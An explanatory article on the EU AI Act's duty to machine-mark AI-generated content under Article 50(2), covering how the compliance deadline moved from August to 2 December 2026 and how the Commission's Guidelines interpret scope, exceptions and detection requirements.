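# The AI Act's watermarking deadline: the European Parliament's November 2026 date and the rule behind it

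## What Parliament voted on in March 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Article 50(2) requires the makers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or video, to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to give these makers until 2 November 2026 to comply. The November date never took effect, because the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026.

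### The law and its timetable

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two aims that are somewhat in tension. In its recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that open an EU law, the legislators called for AI products to move freely across the EU's single market and for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Some national governments had begun to explore their own AI rules, and the legislators feared that diverging rules would fragment the market. The act therefore stops member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act itself allows it. Much of the later argument over dates was about how far to compromise one aim for the sake of the other.

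The rules for an AI system depend on the risk it poses. Article 5 bans certain practices. High-risk systems must meet requirements meant to make them safe. The European Commission (2025) gives border control, law enforcement and autonomous vehicles as possible examples. Another group is subject to transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine or looking at a fabricated picture. All other systems can be sold with no requirements, and when the Commission drafted the act, it estimated that these would make up 85% of AI systems. A system can belong to more than one group. For example, a high-risk system that also generates video must meet both sets of rules, because the transparency duties in Article 50 don't affect the high-risk requirements.

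The legislators staggered the act's start dates. In the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans and general definitions applied from 2 February 2025. Rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run, followed on 2 August 2025. By that day each member state also had to name the authorities that would enforce the act and pass laws on penalties. Most of the remaining rules were to start on 2 August 2026, including the transparency duties and the rules for high-risk systems in listed fields such as education and employment. Enforcement was to start the same day. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to start on 2 August 2027.

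### Providers, deployers and the four duties

The transparency duties apply to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. This applies whether or not they charge for the system, according to the definition on the website of the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A provider outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use its system's output, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

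A firm that builds and sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes campaign pictures with it is a deployer. The agency's designers aren't deployers, because they work under its instructions, and the agency remains responsible if it brings in a freelancer. Someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media for private reasons isn't a deployer either, and the act doesn't apply to that person. If the same person regularly earns money this way, the European Commission treats the activity as professional and the deployer's duties apply. The exclusion of private use accounts for much of the importance of the provider's duty, because when a private individual makes a fake, the provider's mark is the only disclosure that Article 50 requires.

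The table sets out the four duties as they stand in the European Commission's *Article 50*, an online edition of the provision.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | The fact is obvious to a reasonably attentive person |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark artificial or altered audio, images, video and text so that machines can read the mark and detect the content | Assistance with standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input |
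| Article 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is at work on them | Lawful use against crime |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Lighter disclosure for evident art, satire or fiction; none for text under human review and editorial responsibility |

Biometric categorisation means sorting people by traits such as age, sex or eye colour that a system reads from their bodies. All four duties include the exception for lawful crime-fighting in some form. People must be given the required information clearly, no later than when they first encounter the system or the content. All four duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of the duties, and within Article 50 they changed only a later paragraph on codes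 of practice, so the legislative dispute over the marking duty was only about when it would start.

Article 50(2) requires providers to add a mark for machines to read, while Article 50(4) requires deployers to add a label that people can see or hear without any special tool. The European Commission states that a deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's hidden mark to meet the labelling duty. A newspaper that publishes a deepfake therefore has to say so on the page, however well the image generator marked the file.

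The press releases on the vote use the term "watermarking", but the law is broader, and Article 50(2) doesn't specify a technique. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image, that software can read but people normally can't perceive. Signed metadata serves a similar purpose. It is information about a file's origin that is attached to the file and protected by a digital signature, so that tampering can be detected. A detector is a tool that checks content for a mark and reports the result.

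Under the act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be genuine. The definition excludes text, which is why Article 50(4) deals with it separately. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, but it lets deployers take the audience's expectations into account. Special effects in a feature film are unlikely to count, since viewers don't expect them to be real.

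### Why the Commission reopened the act

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of these rules were due to start, the Commission proposed amending them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes two pressures behind the proposal. One was a general campaign for competitiveness. The Commission had promised in February 2025 to cut regulatory burdens, and the Draghi report on the EU economy had warned that excessive regulation could put European companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

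The other pressure was practical and better documented. Much of what companies needed in order to comply was late. There were not yet any harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the technical specifications that show companies how to meet a legal requirement. Member states had been slow to designate their supervisory authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Consultations during 2025 revealed these problems, and the Commission concluded that compliance was costing businesses and public authorities more than it had expected.

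It proposed a flexible start date for the rules on high-risk systems. They would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The concession for generative AI was smaller. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would have six more months, until 2 February 2027, to start marking their output.

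The case for the second concession, the delay for marking, was weaker. The missing standards concerned high-risk systems, so their absence doesn't explain the delay. The final law's recital on the point gives a more modest reason, that providers needed time to adapt their practices without disrupting the market. The Commission estimated that its amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt lists €222.75 million from softening the duty to train staff in AI, up to €204 million from the later high-risk dates, and €2.5 million from extending small-business relief to somewhat larger firms. Those items add up to €429.25 million, so almost none of the estimated savings come from delaying marking.

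Industry groups mostly welcomed the package. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the marking deadline to be delayed by a further six months, for a year in total. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification", and civil society groups and trade unions had already called for the act not to be reopened. There were also complaints that the Commission had carried out no separate impact assessment. The Commission's reason was that the amendments were technical, which not everyone accepted. The criticism that Niestadt reports is mainly about the high-risk delay, the registration of AI systems, staff training and the use of sensitive personal data, so the marking date seems to have been a minor issue for most critics.

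### The vote

A law of this kind needs the agreement of both the Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each settles its own position before the two negotiate. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and kept the Commission's six months for marking.

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the bill jointly. Two members led the work, Arba Kokalari of Sweden, from the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara of Ireland, from the liberal Renew group. The committees adopted their text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that they agreed to give providers more time to comply with the watermarking rules but cut the extension from six months to three, which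 set the date at 2 November 2026.

The full Parliament followed on 26 March, with 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions. It voted to shorten the transition period the Commission had proposed for systems already on the market before 2 August. The press release of that day, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says only that providers would have until 2 November to comply with the watermarking rules, so read alone it suggests a new date for everyone.

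Parliament voted for longer delays for high-risk AI. Rules for systems in the listed fields would apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed these dates as outer limits, but Parliament made them fixed. The trade site PPC Land, in *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, quotes the explanatory statement in which Kokalari and McNamara called postponement "necessary" because standards, guidelines and national oversight were all behind schedule. They objected to the floating start date, which would have left companies waiting for a Commission decision to learn their deadline. Kokalari said after the committee vote that companies needed clarity.

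The same text contained a ban on nudifiers, AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. It exempted systems whose safety measures effectively prevent such use. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but the Council had added a similar one to its own position two weeks earlier. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the measure to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. McNamara said citizens expected the ban from their legislators. The package also included relief for mid-sized firms, lighter obligations for products already covered by their own safety laws, and permission to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

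The vote did not change the law. MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the text Parliament's "final position ahead of negotiations", that is, a mandate setting the terms on which its negotiators could open talks with the Council. After the vote, every provider of generative AI still faced the 2 August 2026 deadline, which would have stayed in place if Parliament and the Council had failed to agree and publish a new law before that day.

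They agreed, and Parliament voted again on 16 June. Its resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that the new position replaces the March amendments. The final law kept both of Parliament's high-risk dates but not its November date for marking.

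## How the deadline became 2 December and which systems it covers

### The date in each text

In its 2024 version, the AI Act required every provider of generative AI to mark its output from 2 August 2026, even for systems already on the market. The act was more lenient with older high-risk systems. Under Article 111(2), those already on the market when the high-risk rules start generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly.

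The Commission also proposed a six-month extension, to 2 February 2027, for older generative systems. Its proposal describes this as a transition period for providers who have to add marking "retroactively".

National governments then worked out the Council's position. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects remarks that 21 member states sent around the end of February. Those that raised timing in their general comments mostly wanted certainty. Denmark welcomed fixed dates for the high-risk rules, and Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential. Finland warned that additions to the bill, such as new bans, would push its adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026", although companies needed to know their obligations well before then. The Council's mandate of 13 March kept the Commission's date for marking.

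Once Parliament had voted for its shorter extension, providers of older systems faced three possible deadlines: 2 August under the law in force, 2 November under Parliament's position and 2 February under the Council's.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that set the deadline at 2 December, one month later than Parliament had wanted and two months earlier than the Council had. The ban on nudifiers starts to apply the same day. On 13 May the Council's representative promised by letter to approve Parliament's position if it matched the deal, which allowed the law to pass without a second round of readings. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. In March, 23 members had abstained. The Council approved the text on 29 June.

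The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that the new law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed. Finland's concern about late adoption was therefore reasonable. Until 27 July, a company that had not prepared its older chatbot for 2 August was relying on a political agreement that was not yet law.

### The arguments over delay

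The official reason for the extension, that providers needed time to adapt, barely changed during the negotiations. Recital 38 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 repeats the Commission's reasoning but replaces "6 months" with "four months". Neither version explains why it settles on that number of months.

The reasoning does at least fit the distinction between old and new systems. A company still building an image generator can include marking in the design, while a company whose generator already has customers must change a running product. If it couldn't do so in time, it would have to withdraw the system from the EU or break the law. This is presumably the disruption the legislators had in mind. However, by August 2026 these companies had known the wording of Article 50(2) for two years.

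They had lacked official guidance on how to comply with it. In November 2025 the Commission still listed guidelines on Article 50 as in preparation. It published the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the marking and labelling duties, on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), its non-binding interpretation of Article 50, came out on 20 July.

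Recital 38 doesn't mention the Code or the Guidelines, but their lateness is probably the better argument for extra time. Under the final law, providers of older systems had 25 weeks from the Code's publication to the deadline. Parliament's date would have given them just under 21 weeks. Denmark had argued in February that guidance, especially on the high-risk rules, should be available at least six months before the rules apply. If the same standard applied to marking, 2 December was about a week too early counting from the Code, and much too early counting from the Guidelines.

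But this argument applies equally to new systems. A company that launched a generator on 3 August had waited for the same Code and Guidelines, yet it got no extra time. Late guidance therefore can't explain the legislators' rule, which makes sense mainly as a way to give companies time to change existing products.

Parliament's reasons for cutting the extension are harder to establish. In the passages PPC Land quotes from their explanatory statement, Kokalari and McNamara defend postponement and fixed dates but don't explain the choice of November. In June, McNamara described the purpose of the omnibus as "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture" and strengthening protections where possible. A shorter delay for marking is consistent with that aim, although he wasn't speaking about marking in particular. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing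 the pause button on the AI Act", which describes the long delays to the high-risk rules much better than the few months for marking.

Groups outside Parliament raised opposing objections. CCIA Europe requested an extra six months, which would have moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, while BEUC and other civil society groups objected to the package as a whole.

The civil society groups' general objection has some force here. Article 50 relies on the provider's mark alone for deepfakes made privately. During the transition period, someone could make one with an older system and post it, and nobody had a duty under Article 50 to disclose it. The most widely used generators in August 2026 were presumably those already on the market. If so, the extension covered most AI-generated content in the EU for four months, except where providers were already marking it voluntarily. CCIA Europe's proposal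 would have tripled that period.

### What Article 111(4) says

The legislators added the extension to the AI Act as a single sentence, Article 111(4). It applies to "Providers of AI systems", so deployers got no extra time. An advertising agency, for example, had to label its deepfakes from 2 August, even if it made them with an older generator that didn't yet mark its output.

The phrase "including general-purpose AI systems" covers products such as the large chatbots, which run on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. The European Commission notes that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to the underlying models, although a provider may choose to build the marking into one. Article 111(4) covers the same types of output as Article 50(2), "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", so all of them got the same deadline, regardless of how difficult each is to mark.

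To qualify, a system must "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2026". In the AI Act, placing on the market means making a system available on the EU market for the first time. A generator that launched in the United States in 2025 and reached the EU in September 2026 doesn't qualify. Neither does one that launched in the EU on 2 August 2026.

This condition creates a problem for systems that a company builds only for its own use. A bank that develops an internal writing assistant doesn't place it on the market but, in the act's terms, puts it into service. Article 111(4) mentions only systems placed on the market, although Article 111(2), on high-risk systems, mentions both. A strict reader could conclude that the bank's assistant had to mark its text from 2 August. In the Guidelines, however, the Commission describes the transition period as covering systems "placed on the market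 or put into service" before that date. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, because changing a running system is as hard for an in-house developer as for any other. But the Guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

The article ties the December date to the system, so a company with one generator on sale in June and another launched in September had until December for the June product only. Recital 38 words the condition slightly differently, referring to "providers who have already placed their systems on the market", which might suggest that an established company gets extra time for everything it sells. But a recital can only help to interpret an article and can't change what it requires.

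Providers of qualifying systems "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 December. The Commission and Parliament both read this as a deadline for compliance, although the phrase alone could mean that providers need only have started work by then. According to the Guidelines, providers must bring their systems into conformity by that day, and Parliament's June press release describes it as the date by which AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable label.

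The sentence refers only to Article 50(2). From 2 August, a chatbot that was already on sale had to tell people they were dealing with AI, even though its provider had until December to mark the text it produced. The European Commission confirms this for systems that both interact with people and generate content. It also says that the lenient treatment of older high-risk systems in Article 111(2) covers only the high-risk requirements, so a high-risk system that generates video had to meet the marking deadline whether or not its design had changed.

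Under the Guidelines, providers don't have to go back and mark content that their systems generated before 2 August 2026, and deployers don't have to label deepfakes from before that date. For text on matters of public interest, the rule depends on the date of publication. If a publisher generated an article in July and published it in September, it needed a label unless an exception applied. The Commission doesn't separately address output that older systems generated between August and December. Their providers had no marking duty during those months, so they presumably don't have to mark that output afterwards.

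### Why some reports give three months

The period from 2 August to 2 December is four months, which matches the figure in recital 38. But *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the law's final adoption on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the law shortened the grace period "from 6 months to 3 months" and gives the new deadline as 2 December 2026. These can't both be correct if the period starts on 2 August.

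The most likely explanation is that the three-month figure survived from Parliament's March position, since 2 November is three months after 2 August, but the notice doesn't explain it. Another three-month figure was in circulation because Parliament's date was three months earlier than the Commission's. PPC Land added to the confusion in March by describing the Commission's proposed six-month period, ending on 2 February 2027, as three months. None of this affects anyone's obligations, because Article 111(4) sets a calendar date rather than a number of months. A provider that counted three months from August would have finished early.

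### Three systems compared

The table shows when the marking duty would have applied to three imaginary systems under each version of the rule.

| System | Original AI Act | Commission and Council | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the EU market in June 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Image generator launched in September 2026 | Day of launch | Day of launch | Day of launch | Day of launch |
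| June system given a new model in October 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027, or October if it counts as new | 2 November 2026, or October if it counts as new | 2 December 2026, or October if it counts as new |

The transition period was designed for cases like the June chatbot. Its provider gained four months compared with the original act, and would have gained three under Parliament's text. In the meantime, the provider still had to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. The December deadline also applied to any pictures the chatbot could produce.

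The dispute over dates did not affect the September image generator, because every version of the extension covered only systems placed on the market before 2 August. Lewis Silkin told clients that newer systems had to comply from that date. A provider launching in September therefore needed working marks on its first day, while competitors with older generators could continue without them until December. This gave companies a reason to launch before 2 August.

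The cut-off could be especially awkward for a small company building on somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up launched an illustration app in September, using a large AI company's image model. As the provider of a new system, it had to mark its images immediately. The large company's own image generator, which had run on the same model since the spring, had until December. The European Commission allows a provider to rely on marks that the model's developer adds if they meet the legal requirements, but the provider remains responsible for showing that they do. If the developer hadn't added any yet, the start-up would have had to add its own or buy them from a third party.

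The system that received a new model in October is the hardest of the three, because the law doesn't define when a changed generative system becomes a new one. The Commission leaves the question open in the part of its Guidelines on dates. In an example elsewhere in the Guidelines, a company modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system, so if it did this in October, it would have had to mark the output from the start. The example doesn't settle whether the original provider also creates a new system when it replaces the model in its own product.

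That provider could make a good argument that it still had until December. Article 111(4) depends on when the system was placed on the market and contains no condition about later changes. Under Article 111(2), which the same law amended, high-risk systems lose their protection if their design changes significantly. A recital of the original act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification" and notes that the act uses that term only for high-risk systems. The legislators evidently knew how to write a condition about later changes but left it out of the rule on marking.

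One could also argue the opposite, that if a new model changes a product enough, the result is a different system that reached the market in October. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 contains similar reasoning for high-risk systems. Under recital 39, further units of the same "type and model" keep the benefit of the earlier date only while the design stays the same. ("Model" here means a version of a product, as with cars.) The purpose of the extension also gives this view some support, since a provider that is already rebuilding its system has a convenient opportunity to add marking. But changing the model doesn't always create that opportunity, because providers can also mark the output after the model has produced it, using separate software that the change needn't affect.

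A product that received a routine model upgrade probably kept the December deadline. This is less clear if the provider relaunched it under a new name or with new abilities, such as generating video for the first time. Parliament's November date would have reduced the problem, since the two possible deadlines would have been at most about one month apart instead of two.

Both possible deadlines have passed, so the upgraded system must now mark its output. It is unclear whether a provider that left its output unmarked in October and November broke the law. That could still matter because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises many of these systems, has five years to act on an infringement.

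## What the marking duty requires

The duty is the same whichever date applies to a system. Article 50(2) sets out the duty, the quality required of the technical means, and the exceptions, in one sentence each. The first sentence requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial or altered, according to ai-act-law.eu's online copy of the article, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

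The word "watermark" comes from recital 133 and doesn't appear in any of these sentences. The recital gives watermarks as one example of a suitable technique, along with metadata, cryptographic methods of proving where content came from, logging and fingerprints. Logging and fingerprinting mean keeping a record of outputs, or of values computed from them, so that software can later match a copy. A provider can therefore comply without a watermark if its marks meet the legal standard.

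### The Guidelines and their standing

The provision is short and leaves a lot open to interpretation. Most of the official interpretation is in the Commission's Guidelines. The Commission first asked for views on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026). It prepared its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) in parallel with the Code of Practice, released it on 8 May 2026, and took comments until 3 June.

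On 20 July, the Commission approved the content of the Guidelines but put off formal adoption until all the language versions existed. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the duties were about to start and that translation would take time. The Guidelines would apply only once formally adopted. Their web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted, offers 23 language versions and gives 5 November as the date of its last update.

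A company that launched an image generator in early August was therefore presumably working from a text that the Commission had approved but not yet formally adopted. This probably made little practical difference, because the Guidelines don't bind anyone even now. In *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026), which discusses the draft, the law firm William Fry expected national authorities and the AI Office to follow the Guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the Guidelines, ends with a warning that the Commission may amend or withdraw them as experience accumulates.

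### Who has to comply

A company that puts a generator on the EU market has to comply wherever it is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows that this part of Article 2 remains in force after the July amendments. The harder case is a company that doesn't sell in the EU but whose output is used there.

Suppose a Brazilian firm offers a video generator only in Brazil, and a customer posts a clip that spreads in Portugal. The European Commission considers that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use shouldn't on its own bring the firm under the marking duty. But it also says authorities may still treat the clip as non-compliant, so the firm's position isn't entirely clear. If the firm knew that a large share of its customers were making advertisements for Portuguese television, it could hardly call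 the use unforeseeable.

If a business buys a chatbot and connects it to its existing software without modifying it, the seller remains the provider. If the business retrains the chatbot and runs it under its own name, it takes on the marking duty for the new version, while the original provider remains responsible for the original. A company that builds a generator in-house and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer, so it must add both the hidden mark and the visible label.

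The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 50. Someone who publishes a complete open-source image generator must therefore build in marking. According to the European Commission, the duty doesn't apply to developers who publish only a component, such as a model or a software tool, that isn't an AI system in itself. The Commission still encourages them to include marks where this is feasible and proportionate.

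This distinction leaves a gap. A laboratory that publishes only the weights of an image model, the numbers the model learned in training, has released a component. A company that builds an app around the weights has to mark the app's images. But if a private individual downloads the weights and runs them at home, it is hard to identify anyone an authority could realistically hold to the duty.

The act doesn't cover some uses. Researchers who build a talking system solely to study whether people can tell it from a human needn't mark its speech, but they must if they also put the system into ordinary service. Companies can test a generator before launch without marking the results, unless they test it in real-world conditions. Providers must still mark output that a customer uses privately, as in the Commission's example of a family that puts deepfakes on its Christmas card.

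Online platforms that merely carry AI content made by others are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve the marks, but Article 50 doesn't oblige them to.

### What counts as output

The four types of content form a closed list, but the European Commission interprets each broadly. Text means characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read for meaning. Audio includes music and other sounds as well as speech. A video with sound needs marks in both the pictures and the soundtrack. Virtual and augmented reality count as video, although the digital meshes that software uses to build a three-dimensional scene don't need their own marks.

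The duty also covers content that is only partly artificial, such as a photograph taken with a camera and then substantially altered with AI, or a text that mixes human and generated passages.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip, produce both content and actions. If an agent writes a report for its user, the provider has to mark the report. The agent's clicks in a web browser and its intermediate reasoning steps don't count as content.

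The Commission also lists outputs that it considers out of scope:

- very short sequences, such as single words, image captions and labels on buttons
- source code, including natural-language comments that form an integral part of it
- messages between machines that no person sees
- material used only inside a closed industrial or product development process, such as the intermediate stages of a film, though not the final output
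- existing content that a system only selects or arranges, such as a playlist
- recordings of data, such as a smart meter's readings

Nothing in Article 50(2) excludes software code, which looks like text because it consists of characters that people can read. The Commission argues that code falls outside the marking duty because the article exists to protect people from deception and preserve trust in information, while code is for computers to execute. Much the same reasoning covers messages between machines.

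The argument is convincing for signals that nobody reads but weaker for image captions, since a false caption under a genuine photograph can mislead readers. There may be a good technical reason to exclude very short texts, but it would fall under the article's feasibility clause, and the Commission treats the exclusion as a matter of scope. A court that preferred the plain wording could bring some of these outputs back under the marking duty.

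### Marked and detectable

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content and to make the marks detectable, and the European Commission says that doing only one isn't enough. A company that put an excellent watermark in every image would still break the law if nobody outside the company could check for it. For each type of mark it uses, the provider must give people who may encounter the content a way to detect the mark. The Commission says these people include ordinary viewers, authorities, journalists, researchers and online platforms.

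"Machine-readable" means software can find, recognise and extract the mark without human help. A visible caption such as "made with AI" is optional for the provider but can help a deployer who later has to label a deepfake. Providers may use one technique or several, as long as the overall solution meets the quality requirements. They can build marking into the model, add the mark during generation or add it afterwards, using an open standard or a specialist company's service.

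The Commission's expectations for detection are more demanding. Providers must rely on publicly available industry-standard detectors that anyone can implement, ideally ones that run on a person's own device. Some techniques do not have such a standard yet, and the Commission says watermarking may lack one at first. Until standards emerge, a provider can use its own detector or a shared one, as long as it works with other companies' detectors. The detector must give results that people can understand.

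Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information no later than their first exposure to the content, but viewers cannot perceive a hidden mark, so the Commission had to interpret the rule creatively. It treats the detector's result as the information, and "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. It is difficult to see how else the rule could work for a hidden mark. But this reading means that, unless a platform reads the mark and displays a notice, Article 50(2) mainly helps people who already doubt the content enough to check it.

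The mark is meant to show how the content was made, not who made it, so the Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. Providers must delete any other personal data involved once detection is finished. They do not have to keep a full provenance chain, which is a record of where a piece of content came from and every change since.

### Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable

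The article's second sentence sets four quality criteria without defining them. The table simplifies the European Commission's definitions and gives an invented example of how a provider might fail each criterion.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's own marks, so people can distinguish its system's output from other content | The detector misses the mark in an image straight from the generator |
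| Reliable | It identifies the output accurately in normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system makes | It works for photographs but often reports human-made drawings as artificial |
| Robust | It remains accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The mark disappears when someone crops the image |
| Interoperable | Different companies' marking and detection solutions work together, whichever techniques they use | A journalist has to try a separate detector for every company |

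Reliability and robustness measure nearly the same ability, but reliability concerns content in normal conditions, while robustness concerns content that someone has changed, whether innocently or to remove the mark. Interoperability differs from the other requirements because a provider can't achieve it alone. Other companies' detectors will miss a provider's watermark, however good it is, unless the companies agree on a common method or share access to one another's tools.

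None of the Commission's definitions includes a number, so they set no limit on how many marked images a detector may miss or how many unmarked items it may report as marked. The Commission asks whether the techniques together satisfy the criteria "to the legally required degree", so one technique can compensate for the weaknesses of another. That degree varies because the Act requires the four qualities only as far as is technically feasible, considering the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

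A solution is technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology and engineering methods. They don't have to invent a technique or use one that isn't on the market. The test is objective, so if suitable tools exist, a start-up can't argue that marking is infeasible because it employs only two engineers.

The Commission also accepts that the cost of marking may sometimes be out of proportion to a small gain in transparency, but it describes these cases narrowly. One example is a car's navigation system, whose output is mainly instructions and stays inside the vehicle. Metadata that would be too fragile elsewhere may therefore be enough, if technical measures stop anyone exporting the output.

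For some industrial and business-to-business systems, the Commission would waive marking and detection entirely. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design, and meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. There must also be safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A system that writes maintenance instructions for a factory's own technicians might qualify. A service that writes marketing copy for other businesses wouldn't, because the copy isn't technical and the public will read it.

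Video games and virtual reality can also be exempt from marking when they generate scenes that players see once and nobody records, but the provider has to show that marking isn't technically feasible and tell players that the content is artificial.

The waiver for businesses goes further than the text of the article, which lets providers consider cost when choosing a technical solution but doesn't mention business customers. The Commission bases the waiver on the principle of proportionality. The waiver is sensible, since nobody gains much from a watermark in a factory's internal maintenance schedule, but companies that use it are relying on a non-binding document.

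The "state of the art" means good practice that the technical community accepts, based on established findings. It doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. Providers have to keep adapting as accepted practice develops, so marks that are good enough on 2 December 2026 may not be a few years later.

### Editing, small changes and police work

The article's third sentence exempts assistance with standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and uses the law authorises for fighting crime.

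The first two overlap heavily, and the Commission gives a single list of examples for both. Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. It covers corrections to grammar, format and technical quality. Whether a change is substantial must be judged case by case, using factors such as the type of content, its style and the effect on its meaning. When an app both generates pictures and makes minor corrections, its provider must mark the generated pictures but not the corrected ones.

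The table applies the European Commission's examples to some common tasks.

| Task | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No |
| Translating a text | No |
| Transcribing a conversation | No |
| Summarising a text | Yes |
| Minor colour correction | No |
| Extreme colour or contrast changes | Yes, if they change the meaning, intent and message |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | No |
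| Blurring a face | No |
| Removing a person from a photograph | Yes, if it changes the meaning and substance |
| Changing a person's body shape or skin colour | Yes |
| Generating software code | No, because code is out of scope |

Translation is probably the most surprising entry, because an AI translator generates every word of its output, which hardly sounds like standard editing. The exemption makes more sense under the rule on substantial changes, because a good translation preserves the meaning of the original. A summary also preserves much of the meaning, but deciding what to omit can change the message. The Commission also requires a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A written AI translation of a politician's speech therefore needs no mark, but a dubbed recording in a clone of the politician's voice presumably does.

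It is less clear whether rewritten text needs a mark. Suppose an office worker asks a writing assistant to make a casual email formal without changing its meaning. The Commission says in its definition that material changes affecting "meaning, style or intent" go beyond standard editing, and the email's style has changed. But the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure and meaning together, and it exempts "minor stylistic polishing". A cautious provider would mark the email, but one that processes millions of small rewrites a day might reasonably conclude from the example that the email doesn't need a mark.

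Whether a photograph needs a mark after a person is removed depends on who the person is and what the picture shows. If someone erases a minister from a picture of a meeting, the picture misrepresents who attended, so it needs a mark. Erasing a stranger from the edge of a holiday photograph may not change its meaning or substance. The software usually can't tell these cases apart, and the provider has to decide in advance how its eraser tool will handle them. The simplest solution is to mark every picture from which the tool removes a person, even though the law may not require it for all of them.

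The Commission counts colouring old photographs as a minor alteration, even though the software has to guess colours that the original doesn't contain. But it requires a mark for altering a person's skin colour, and colouring a black-and-white portrait involves choosing a skin tone. A badly wrong choice could mislead people about who the sitter was. The Commission doesn't discuss such a case, but its general test, whether the change affects the meaning, would allow an authority to demand a mark.

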